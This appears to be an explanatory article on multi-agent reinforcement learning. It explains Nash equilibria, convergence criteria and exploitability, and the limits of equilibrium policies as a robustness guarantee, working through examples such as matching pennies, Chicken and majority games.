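# Convergence to Nash equilibrium as a robustness guarantee for multi-agent reinforcement learning

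## What does it mean for learning agents to converge to a Nash equilibrium?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and the choice can be random. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do, as when two programs play poker or robots share a warehouse floor.

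An agent learning alone has a clear target, the policy that earns the most. When several agents learn together, the policy that earns the most for one depends on the policies of the others. Researchers therefore usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Most algorithms in the field are designed to converge to such a point, according to Zhang, Yang and Başar in their survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Whether agents trained to equilibrium will also hold up when another agent behaves differently from the ones they trained with depends in part on exactly what has converged, because "converges" can mean many different things.

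### Markov games

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n
- a set S of states
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ when the agents jointly take the actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′)
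- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1.

At each step, all agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent then receives its own reward, and the game moves to a new state. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a foraging task as an example. The state lists where the agents and items are on a grid and which items remain. Each agent can move, try to collect an item, or do nothing. Some items are too heavy for one agent, so two must collect them together.

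The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. If π = (π₁, …, πₙ) is the joint policy, meaning the list of everyone's policies, then its value to agent i from state s is the expected discounted sum of that agent's rewards:

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ rᵢ(1) + γ² rᵢ(2) + … ], starting in s, with every agent following π.

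This differs from the single-agent case because the whole list π appears on the left, and agent i controls only one entry of it.

In a zero-sum game the agents' payoffs add up to zero, so with two agents one's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game the payoffs can be related in any way. In the simplest case of the model, the agents play once and all choose at the same time, as in most of the worked examples below. To cover poker, the model has to be extended so that agents see only part of the state.

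### Best responses, equilibria and gaps

Fix the policies of everyone except agent i and write them π₋ᵢ. A best response is a policy that earns agent i the most against them:

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ), taken over all policies πᵢ.

There may be several. A joint policy π\* is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, that is, if for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ

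Vᵢ(s; πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*).

The other agents' policies are starred on both sides of the inequality, so the definition only covers what happens when one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs.

Definitions differ on which starting states they consider. Zhang and colleagues require the inequality to hold from every state, whereas Albrecht and colleagues require it only for the expected return under a given distribution of starting states. An equilibrium in the weaker sense can include poor behaviour in states that equilibrium play never reaches.

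Exact equilibria are often out of reach for a computer. With more than two agents the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, and training stops after finitely many steps anyway. Hence the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing alone. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) writes this for every distribution μ over starting states:

Vᵢ(μ; πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Vᵢ(μ; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) − ε.

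The Nash gap adds up the possible gains. Let Vᵢ(†, π₋ᵢ) stand for what agent i earns when it plays a best response to π₋ᵢ. Then

Gap(π) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(†, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

The gap is zero if and only if the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium. Computing it requires solving a single-agent problem for each agent in turn, with the other agents' policies held fixed. In large games, these problems have to be solved with another round of reinforcement learning, and if that fails to find the best response, the measured gap is too small.

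For two-player zero-sum games there is also a measure for one policy by itself. Such a game has a value v, the payoff that the first player can secure and the second can hold it to. The exploitability of the first player's policy is the shortfall from v against an opponent that plays a best response:

Expl(π₁) = v − V₁(π₁, †).

The second player's exploitability has the same form with the signs reversed, and the two exploitabilities add up to the Nash gap.

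A small gap sounds like closeness to an equilibrium, and this is true in one direction only. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (2023), which takes the largest gap over all states of a two-player zero-sum game, bounds that gap by the distance between the current policies and the set of equilibria. So policies near an equilibrium have a small gap. The reverse can fail badly in general-sum games, as Albrecht and colleagues show with a game in which the first agent picks A or B and the second picks C or D:

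| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C), where each agent receives 100. At (B, D), each agent receives only 1. The second agent could gain 1 by switching to C, and the first would lose by switching to A, so (B, D) is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1. This ε would be the same if the payoff at (A, C) were a million instead of 100.

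### Existence, and the trouble with several equilibria

Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and actions, played once, has an equilibrium if players may randomize. Fink extended the result to Markov games in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964), showing that every discounted Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) contains a new existence proof for a wider class of Markov games.

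Fink remarks that his argument still holds if the players may use only some of their policies, as long as the permitted set is closed and convex (so that any blend of two permitted policies is also permitted). Modern systems may not meet this condition, because the policies that a neural network of a given size can represent need not form a convex set. When they don't, the theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists among them.

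The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique. For example, in a game where two agents each choose A or B, each might receive 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. A third equilibrium is for both to choose by tossing a fair coin, which earns each only 5 on average. If an agent trained to the first equilibrium is paired with one trained to the second, both earn nothing, although each has learned its half of an equilibrium perfectly.

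### Matching pennies

Two players each show one side of a coin. The matching player wins 1 if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ; the other player's payoff is the opposite.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching player shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matching player shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

If both agents play each action with probability 1/2, each has an expected payoff of 0. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, because every policy has an expected payoff of 0 against an opponent who plays this way. This pair of policies is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.

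Now suppose the matching player shows heads with probability 0.6. An opponent who always shows tails loses when the matching player also shows tails, 40 per cent of the time, and wins otherwise. The matching player's expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so its exploitability is 0.2. In general, a player who shows heads with probability p has exploitability |2p − 1|, which rises to 1 if the player always shows the same side.

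Matching pennies also shows that whether an equilibrium exists can depend on which policies are permitted. If both players must pick a side and stick to it, no equilibrium exists, because at each of the four outcomes the loser would rather switch.

### Learning next to another learner

In independent learning, each agent updates from its own observations and rewards, without access to the others' policies or payoffs. The other agents become part of its surroundings. From where agent i stands, the chance that its action aᵢ leads from s to s′ is

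Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), summed over the others' possible actions a₋ᵢ.

The rules of the game, P, never change, but Pᵢ drifts during training because the other agents are also learning, which changes π₋ᵢ. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. In matching pennies, if the matching player shows heads with probability 0.6, the opponent gains 0.2 on average by playing tails and loses 0.2 by playing heads. If the matching player drifts to 0.4, the two figures swap, and what the opponent had learned about the value of tails is now wrong. Single-agent convergence proofs generally assume a stationary environment, and Albrecht and colleagues note that the usual conditions for those proofs are mostly not enough once several agents learn together.

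No-regret learning is a weaker requirement, which an agent can meet without knowing anything about how the others learn. An agent's regret is how much more the best single fixed choice would have earned against the same moves by the others. Albrecht and colleagues work through ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. Their first agent earned −21 in total, where constant defection would have earned −15, so its average regret was 0.6 a round. An agent meets the no-regret requirement if this average falls to zero or below as the rounds go on.

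When every agent in a one-shot game learns this way, the frequencies of their joint actions over time approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of play from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. It is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because the agents' choices may depend on one another, for example through a shared signal such as a traffic light. In Chicken, two drivers on a collision course each choose to stay or leave. If both leave, each gets 6, and if both stay, they crash and get 0. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A signal that selects each of the three outcomes without a crash a third of the time gives each driver 5 on average. A driver who commits beforehand to either action, while the other obeys the signal, averages only about 4.67. Without the signal, however, the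 agents' separate policies need not form an equilibrium of any kind.

### What "converges" can cover

A Nash equilibrium is a static concept, as Lu and Yan point out in *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), and cannot describe cycles. Convergence is a property of the sequence of joint policies π¹, π², π³, … that training produces. Albrecht and colleagues' main criterion is that this sequence approaches some equilibrium π\* as the amount of data grows without limit. Many published results establish something weaker, and the differences matter to anyone deploying the final policy.

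Sometimes the agents' payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium but their policies do not. In matching pennies, suppose the matching player chooses one side with probability 0.6 and the opponent chooses each side with equal probability. Both expect a payoff of 0, as they would in equilibrium, but a different opponent could exploit the matching player's bias. A deployer can therefore use converged values to judge how a policy performs against its training partners, but not how it would perform against other opponents.

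Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all the policies used during training approaches an equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence means that the current policy does. In matching pennies, a player that alternates between always playing heads and always playing tails has an average policy of even odds, with exploitability 0, but each policy it used has exploitability 1. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the other's past average. Its policies are deterministic, so none of them can be the equilibrium of matching pennies, though their average can approach it. An average-iterate guarantee doesn't cover the final checkpoint. In a one-shot game, the deployer can use the guarantee by storing the policies from training and drawing one at random before each play.

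Some results show that play approaches the set of equilibria, but it may never settle on one of them. The equilibrium that the deployed policy belongs to then depends on when training stopped. This is harmless when all equilibria are equally good and strategies from different equilibria can be combined to form another equilibrium, as in two-player zero-sum games. It is harmful in the game of matching choices above.

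A global convergence result holds for any initial policies, while a local one holds only if the initial policies are already close enough to the equilibrium. A team that begins training from a randomly initialized network usually cannot check this, because it would have to know the equilibrium first. A local theorem is therefore evidence about the deployed policy only if something else brought training close enough to the equilibrium.

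Convergence can be proved in the limit or with a bound on the error after a stated number of steps. Only the second kind of result limits how bad a deployed policy can be, because training always stops after finitely many steps. The bound is useful only if training ran long enough to make it small, and how long that takes depends heavily on the rate. An error that halves at every step (a case of what mathematicians call a linear rate) falls about a thousandfold in ten steps, while an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps takes a million steps to fall that far.

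In complex games, teams often check none of this and instead stop training when the learning curves, which plot reward against training time, go flat. Albrecht and colleagues warn that returns can level off even when the joint policy meets none of the convergence criteria they list.

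## What does an equilibrium guarantee when another agent changes its behaviour?

A team that has trained several agents together will often deploy one of them among agents it has never met. The case for expecting it to cope runs as follows:

1. Training has brought the agents to a Nash equilibrium.
2. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its policy alone.
3. Therefore each agent will keep performing well if another agent changes its policy.

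*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this argument before testing it on a Go program that learned by self-play, which means training against copies or earlier versions of itself. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which is unexploitable in a game like Go, so one might hope that self-play makes a program robust.

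Step 3 can be read in two ways. On the incentive reading, the other agents have no reason to change their policies, so they are unlikely to. On the safety reading, an agent's payoff doesn't fall even if another agent does change its policy.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium supports the incentive reading directly. Zhang and colleagues explain the concept in those terms, and they list robustness against adversarial agents separately, as an additional criterion. The safety reading needs something more. For two agents, the equilibrium condition on agent 2 is

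V₂(π₁\*, π₂) ≤ V₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) for every policy π₂.

This limits what agent 2 can earn by changing. The safety reading concerns what happens to agent 1 after the same change:

V₁(π₁\*, π₂) ≥ V₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) for every policy π₂.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't relate V₁ to V₂, so any relation has to come from the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, V₁ = −V₂, and multiplying the upper inequality by −1 gives the lower one. In a fully cooperative game, both agents receive the same reward, so V₁ = V₂. A partner's mistake then lowers V₁ and V₂ by the same amount, which gives the partner a good reason to avoid mistakes but doesn't limit the loss if it makes one. In the game of matching choices from the previous section, a single mistake reduces each agent's reward from 10 to 0.

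The encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* notes that a best reply to one combination of strategies may do poorly against another, and that play away from equilibrium requires some player to choose badly or misperceive the situation. A robustness guarantee matters most in those cases, because the agents people worry about are often faulty, badly trained or pursuing a goal nobody modelled.

### Two agents with opposed interests

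In two-player zero-sum games the safety reading is a theorem, and it survives the errors that real training leaves behind. Suppose training ends with policies π₁ and π₂ whose Nash gap is δ. Let V stand for the first player's payoff, so that the second player's payoff is −V, and let v be the value of the game. Since the second player gains by pushing V down, the gap is

δ = [max V(π₁′, π₂) − V(π₁, π₂)] + [V(π₁, π₂) − min V(π₁, π₂′)],

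where the maximum runs over all policies π₁′ of the first player and the minimum over all policies π₂′ of the second. The term V(π₁, π₂) cancels, which leaves

δ = max V(π₁′, π₂) − min V(π₁, π₂′).

The maximum is at least v, because the first player has some policy that secures v against every opponent, including π₂. Rearranging gives

min V(π₁, π₂′) = max V(π₁′, π₂) − δ ≥ v − δ.

The left-hand side is the worst expected payoff that π₁ can receive. The first player's trained policy therefore has an expected payoff of at least v − δ against every opponent, and by the same argument the second player's has at least −v − δ. At an exact equilibrium, δ is zero, so the first player is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least v.

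The proof relies on these games having a value, which John von Neumann established in 1928 with his minimax theorem. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing programs, uses that theorem to show that an equilibrium policy in these games is the same as a maximin policy, one that makes an agent's worst-case payoff as high as possible. An agent that finds its half of an equilibrium has therefore also maximised its worst-case payoff, which does not depend on how the opponent actually behaves.

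In matching pennies, where the value is 0, the bound can be exact or pessimistic. If the matching player shows heads with probability 0.6 and the opponent shows heads with probability 0.5, the opponent could gain 0.2 by always showing tails, and the matching player could gain nothing by changing policy. The gap is therefore 0.2, and the guarantee of −0.2 is exactly the matching player's worst case. If the opponent also shows heads with probability 0.6, the gap rises to 0.4 because it includes both players' errors. The guarantee then drops to −0.4, although the matching player's policy and worst case are unchanged.

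The guarantee holds against every opponent, including one that knows π₁ in full, remembers everything that has happened, or learns as it plays. Once π₁ is fixed, the opponent faces a single-agent problem, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* proves for finite game trees that such a problem always has a deterministic best policy. Memory and learning can help an opponent find that policy, but they can't improve on it. The only restriction is that the opponent can't know π₁'s random draws in advance, because an opponent who knew them in matching pennies, for example, would win every round.

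The guarantee concerns expected payoffs, so an equilibrium player can still lose a particular game. It can also lose on average if the rules favour the other side, since v may be negative. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) therefore describes the property as "unbeatability" for a player who alternates between the two roles. Such a player's expected winnings in the better role at least offset its expected losses in the worse one.

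In practice δ is also hard to know. As the previous section explained, if the search for a best response fails, the measured gap is too small and the guarantee computed from it is too strong. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can compute exploitability exactly in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a proof of robustness would need an upper bound.

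### Why any equilibrium will do against an opponent

A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but a team need not worry about which one its agent has learned. Suppose (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are both equilibria. The first player doesn't gain by leaving (a₁, a₂) for b₁, and the second doesn't gain by leaving (b₁, b₂) for a₂. Hence

V(a₁, a₂) ≥ V(b₁, a₂) ≥ V(b₁, b₂).

Swapping the labels a and b gives

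V(b₁, b₂) ≥ V(a₁, b₂) ≥ V(a₁, a₂).

All four payoffs must therefore be equal. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) compares two equilibria in this way to show that players have no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another.

The policies are also interchangeable. The pair (b₁, a₂) is itself an equilibrium, because b₁ guarantees the first player at least v and a₂ limits the first player to at most v. If two companies trained poker programs separately and reached different equilibria, the programs could play each other and neither would have a lower expected payoff than in its own equilibrium.

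A mixture of equilibrium strategies also keeps the guarantee, because the set of equilibria is convex, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) derives from linear programming. However, the player has to mix them by picking one strategy at random before the game starts, not by averaging them at each move. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives an example in which one policy reaches a position with probability 0.64 and another with probability 0.04. Picking one of the two at random before the game reaches it with probability 0.34. Averaging their probabilities at each move reaches it with probability only 0.25, so the result is a different policy, and the guarantee may not carry over to it.

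### Protection without exploitation

A policy that is safe against everyone may win very little from a weak opponent. In matching pennies, an opponent who always shows heads is as exploitable as possible. The matching player could earn 1 a round by always showing heads too, but its equilibrium policy, which shows heads or tails with equal probability, earns 0 on average.

Some of the opponent's mistakes do raise the equilibrium player's payoff. Suppose the opponent may also forfeit a round, which gives the matching player a payoff of 1. Forfeiting is never a best response to even odds, so the equilibrium player gets 1 whenever the opponent forfeits. More generally, an exact equilibrium policy earns more than v when the opponent's policy isn't a best response to it, and exactly v otherwise. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why programs that play near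 an equilibrium often beat people at complex two-player games. People stray far from equilibrium, so the program can win without looking for their particular weaknesses.

An agent that exploits an opponent's weaknesses gives up some protection. Always showing heads is the best response to an opponent who always shows heads, but it loses every round if that opponent switches to tails. A team has to decide how confident it is in its model of the opponent before it accepts that risk.

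### When the agents' interests are not opposed

Without the zero-sum condition, the safety reading can fail at an equilibrium that looks as solid as possible. In this game the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −10, 0.99 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top-left is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates from it alone does worse. The row player would lose 2 by switching to the bottom row, and the column player would lose 0.01 by switching to the right column. It is also the only equilibrium, because left gives the column player a higher payoff than right in both rows. The players therefore can't miscoordinate by aiming for different equilibria.

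If the column player plays right anyway, its payoff falls by 0.01 and the row player's falls by 12, to −10. The row player would have earned 0 by playing bottom, whatever the column player did. No policy guarantees more than 0, because one that plays top with probability p earns −10p against an opponent who plays right. So 0 is the row player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself, and the equilibrium policy can earn 10 less than that. Replacing the −10 with −1,000,000 would not change the column player's incentives.

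A weaker link between equilibria and security levels holds in every game. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) states that each player's payoff at a Nash equilibrium is at least its security level. This is because a best response must do at least as well as the player's safest policy, which earns at least the security level. Here the row player's equilibrium payoff is 2, above its security level of 0. But the inequality applies only while everyone stays at the equilibrium, so it guarantees the row player nothing once the column player deviates.

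Top can still be a reasonable choice. If the column player mistakenly plays right with probability q, top earns 2 − 12q on average, which is more than bottom earns as long as q is below 1/6. The row player therefore has to judge whether q is below that threshold, and the equilibrium calculation doesn't provide an estimate of q.

A small Nash gap does not guarantee a payoff close to the equilibrium payoff either. Suppose training ends with the row player choosing the top row and the column player slipping exactly one time in six. The column player could gain only about 0.0017 by never slipping, and the row player could gain nothing by switching, because its expected payoff is 0 from either row. The Nash gap is about 0.0017, which most teams would regard as convergence, but the row player expects 0 instead of the 2 it would get at the exact equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a gap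 of 0.0017 would keep each player's expected payoff within 0.0017 of the game's value.

The incentive reading also has a weakness in this game, because it assumes that the designers know the other agent's payoffs. If the column player's payoff at top-right changes from 0.99 to 1.01, an error of 0.02, the column player prefers right when the row player plays top, and top-left is no longer an equilibrium. In the only remaining equilibrium, the row player plays top about 99 per cent of the time, the column player plays right one time in six, and the row player expects 0. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) calls Nash equilibrium brittle in general-sum Markov games partly because of such jumps. An arbitrarily small error in estimated payoffs can move the selected equilibrium a long way, and an agent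 that learns payoffs with a neural network always has some error.

### Three players whose payoffs sum to zero

With three or more players, having payoffs that sum to zero is not enough to make the players safe. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* explains that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a dummy player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. In the game above, the dummy would receive −3 at top-left and 9.01 at top-right. The row player still loses 12 when the column player slips from left to right, and the payoffs still sum to zero because the dummy gains what the other two players lose.

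In a game where all three players make real choices, two of them can also combine against the third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* analyses a majority game of this kind. The players choose simultaneously, each naming one of the other two. If two players name each other, they receive 1/2 each and the third pays 1. If no two players name each other, nobody pays anything.

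When every player names each of the others with probability 1/2, the eight possible combinations are equally likely. A given player is in the winning pair in four of them, gaining 1/2 each time, and loses 1 in two others, so its expected payoff is 4/8 × 1/2 − 2/8 × 1 = 0. This is an equilibrium because naming either opponent gives the same expected payoff when both opponents choose at random.

Now suppose player 1 always names player 2, while the other two still choose with even odds. Half the time, player 2 names player 1 and they form a pair. A quarter of the time, players 2 and 3 name each other, and in the remaining quarter there is no pair. Player 1's expected payoff is still 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/4 × 1 = 0, but player 3's is now 1/4 × 1/2 − 1/2 × 1 = −3/8.

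| Behaviour | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use even odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 always names player 2 | 0 | 3/8 | −3/8 |
| Players 1 and 2 always name each other | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |

Player 3 can respond by always naming player 2, but this only raises its expected payoff to −1/4. Player 2 now has a reason to name player 1, which earns it a certain 1/2, whereas naming player 3 earns it 1/4 on average. If player 2 does so, player 3 loses 1 in every round whatever it does. Players 1 and 2 don't need to conspire for this to happen, since player 1's change doesn't lower its own payoff and player 2's change is a best response.

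The end point is also a Nash equilibrium, because none of the three players can gain by changing alone. So this zero-sum game has equilibria that give player 3 different payoffs, which can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Each player's security level is −1, well below its expected payoff of 0 when all three randomise with even odds.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that participants form no coalitions and that each acts independently, without collaboration or communication. Later equilibrium concepts cover coalitions and faulty agents, but an ordinary Nash equilibrium does not. A team whose agents will meet two or more others with a common owner therefore has no reason to expect a Nash equilibrium to account for coordination between those others.

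Ge and colleagues show that the problem can arise even when opponents don't coordinate on different roles. In their version of the majority game, each of three players chooses 0 or 1. A lone dissenter loses 1, which the other two split equally, and everyone scores 0 if all three agree. A player who chooses 0 with probability p loses p on average if both opponents choose 1, and 1 − p if both choose 0. No policy can therefore guarantee more than −1/2, even against opponents who always behave identically to each other. Ge and colleagues conclude that every fixed policy is exploitable in such multiplayer games, so an agent must model its opponents to be sure of an equal share of the payoffs, which is 0 in this game.

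They also built a 30-player game to show that an agent can do badly even when its opponents are not hostile. Action C beats the other two actions when at most a fifth of the players choose A, and loses to both when more do. If everyone chooses C, a player who switches alone loses 29, so this is a strict equilibrium with a very strong incentive to stay. All the self-play methods they tried converged to it. They then placed the trained agent among 29 opponents with a fixed policy of choosing A 39.9 per cent of the time, B 60 per cent and C hardly ever. The agent lost 12.67 a game on average, while a learner trained against the same opponents settled on B and earned 1.

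Ge and colleagues designed this game to break self-play, so it doesn't show how often equilibrium policies fail in games people play. Programs trained largely by self-play have reached expert level or better in six-player poker, four-player Mahjong and seven-player Diplomacy. One reason may be that strangers at a table rarely coordinate. For symmetric zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1, Ge and colleagues prove that a player's expected payoff against n − 1 opponents drawn at random from a pool of N differs by at most 2(n − 2)²/N from the expected payoff against n − 1 copies of the pool's average player. For six-player poker with a pool of 10,000, this bound is 0.0032. Random seating therefore removes most of the danger from coalitions, but an equilibrium policy may still do badly against the average player.

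### Why nothing holds agents to the exact odds

In the majority game, Player 1 could change its policy without lowering its expected payoff, and the same is true of any agent that randomizes at an equilibrium. Such an agent's expected payoff is the average of its actions' expected payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If one action it uses had a higher expected payoff than another, the agent could gain by shifting probability towards the better one, which would contradict the definition of equilibrium. All the actions it uses must therefore have the same expected payoff, so any other mixture of them earns the agent just as much, as long as the other agents keep their policies.

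An agent's own payoff thus gives it no reason to use the equilibrium probabilities, which matter because they keep the other agents indifferent. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent has a separate reason to use them, because departing from them can make it exploitable. But that reason depends on an opponent who might respond, and the equilibrium inequality assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed.

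How much a player loses when another changes its behaviour depends on the game. In matching pennies, a player who uses even odds expects 0 whatever the other does. In Chicken, from the previous section, the loss is considerable. Two drivers who both stay get 0, and one who leaves alone gets 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stays with probability 1/3 and expects about 4.67. If the second driver starts staying every time while the first keeps to the equilibrium odds, the second still expects 4.67, but the first expects only 2/3 × 2, or about 1.33, which is less than the 2 it could have guaranteed itself by always leaving.

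In Chicken, therefore, the incentive reading gives almost no protection at the mixed equilibrium, because by deviating the other driver would not lose even the 0.01 that deterred the column player earlier. Strict equilibria avoid this weakness, but they are always deterministic, and some games, such as matching pennies, have none.

Indifference also affects training. When the others play their exact equilibrium strategies, an agent's expected reward is the same for every action it uses, so its rewards don't correct a small random shift in its policy.

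### Guarantees about training and about the finished policy

A convergence theorem and the bound v − δ rest on different assumptions about the other agents. Typically, the theorem guarantees that the agents' policies approach an equilibrium if every agent follows a given algorithm. If one agent follows another algorithm, stops learning early or reports false rewards, the theorem no longer applies. In self-play, the designers run every copy of the agent and can prevent such deviations, but companies whose pricing agents learn in the same market don't control one another's agents.

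In a two-player zero-sum game, the bound v − δ does not depend on how either player was trained. A policy with a small gap has the same guarantee whether it came from self-play, a linear program or a textbook. The bound does require the policy to stay fixed and the game to keep the same actions, information and payoffs. Wang and colleagues assume a fixed policy in their attack on the Go program, and note that this fits the common case of a pre-trained model whose weights no longer change.

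A convergence proof for a two-player zero-sum game therefore supports step 3 in two stages. First, the agents must follow the algorithm long enough for the gap to become small. After that, the guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. In general-sum games and games with more than two players, only the first stage applies. Training may produce an equilibrium if the other agents follow the algorithm, but the deployed agent's performance still depends on how they behave afterwards.

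The bound no longer holds for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, because its policy may move away from the one whose gap the team measured. A no-regret learner has a different guarantee. In a repeated two-player zero-sum game, the best fixed action against the opponent's past moves would have earned an average of at least v per round. An agent with average regret r has by definition earned at most r less per round than that action, so its average payoff is at least v − r, whether or not the opponent follows any algorithm. The same reasoning works in general-sum games, with the security level in place of v. In the game above, a no-regret row player would move to the bottom row if the column player kept playing right, but it would lose 10 each time it played top against right before switching.

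With more players, continued learning can achieve more than the security level, but only if the opponents are predictable enough. Ge and colleagues prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game, a no-regret learner facing opponents who all use one fixed policy earns an equal share on average, apart from an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of games played. If the opponents change their shared policy slowly, a learner designed to track changes can still come close to an equal share. If they can change it arbitrarily from one game to the next, no learning method secures an equal share in some games.

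## Why do learning agents circle an equilibrium, and how can they be made to settle?

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games is useful only if training makes the Nash gap small. The usual training method takes small steps in whatever direction currently raises a policy's reward, but in matching pennies these steps make the gap grow.

### Gradient steps in matching pennies

Let x be the probability that the matching player shows heads minus the probability that it shows tails, and let y be the same difference for the opponent. A player who shows heads 60 per cent of the time therefore has a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Both variables range from −1 to 1 and are zero when heads and tails are equally likely. The matching player's expected payoff is the probability that the coins match minus the probability that they differ, which equals xy, and the opponent's is −xy.

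The gradient of a player's payoff is the rate at which it changes as the player changes its own policy. Here it is y for the matching player and −x for the opponent. If both take a step of size η at the same moment, the new positions are

x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) becomes

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore takes the players farther from equilibrium, wherever they are. The table follows them with η = 0.1 from a start at which only the matching player is off even odds.

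| Step | Matching player's chance of heads | Opponent's chance of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 16 | 0.497 | 0.392 | 0.217 |
| 32 | 0.383 | 0.506 | 0.235 |
| 47 | 0.496 | 0.626 | 0.253 |
| 63 | 0.637 | 0.501 | 0.274 |

The matching player favours heads, so the opponent shifts towards tails. The matching player follows, which sends the opponent back to heads. After 63 steps the players have completed roughly one lap and are 37 per cent farther from the equilibrium. After 200 steps the distance has grown about 2.7 times, to 0.54, and after about 330 steps one player reaches a probability of 0 or 1. Clipping the probabilities at those limits stops the distance from growing, but the players keep circling. On each lap, both pass through policies that always show one side, where exploitability is 1.

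The gradient step is perpendicular to the line between the players' position and the equilibrium. Infinitely small steps would therefore trace a circle, but a finite step follows the tangent and lands outside the circle. Reducing the step size η only slows this outward drift. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and ends 3 per cent farther from the equilibrium.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), a paper on pairs of neural networks that train against each other, proves the same divergence when x and y have many dimensions and no limits. If the players instead take turns moving, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero, according to *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018).

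### Cycling in regularised learning

Many no-regret methods belong to a family called follow the regularised leader. Each player scores every action by the total payoff it would have earned so far, then plays the mixture that maximises expected score minus a penalty. The penalty keeps the player from jumping to the leading action. A quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient learning. An entropy penalty, which favours spreading probability over many actions, gives multiplicative weights, where an action's probability grows exponentially with its score.

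*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies this family in continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps. It proves that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, then play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players in which each linked pair plays a zero-sum game.

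Two properties produce the cycling. First, a set of starting scores keeps its volume as play evolves, so it can't shrink to a point. This is because an action's payoff depends on the opponent's mixed strategy but not on the player's own. Second, a quantity that stays constant along each path keeps the score differences bounded. In matching pennies with infinitely small gradient steps, this quantity is the squared distance from even odds. Poincaré proved that a system with both properties keeps returning close to where it started, for almost every starting point.

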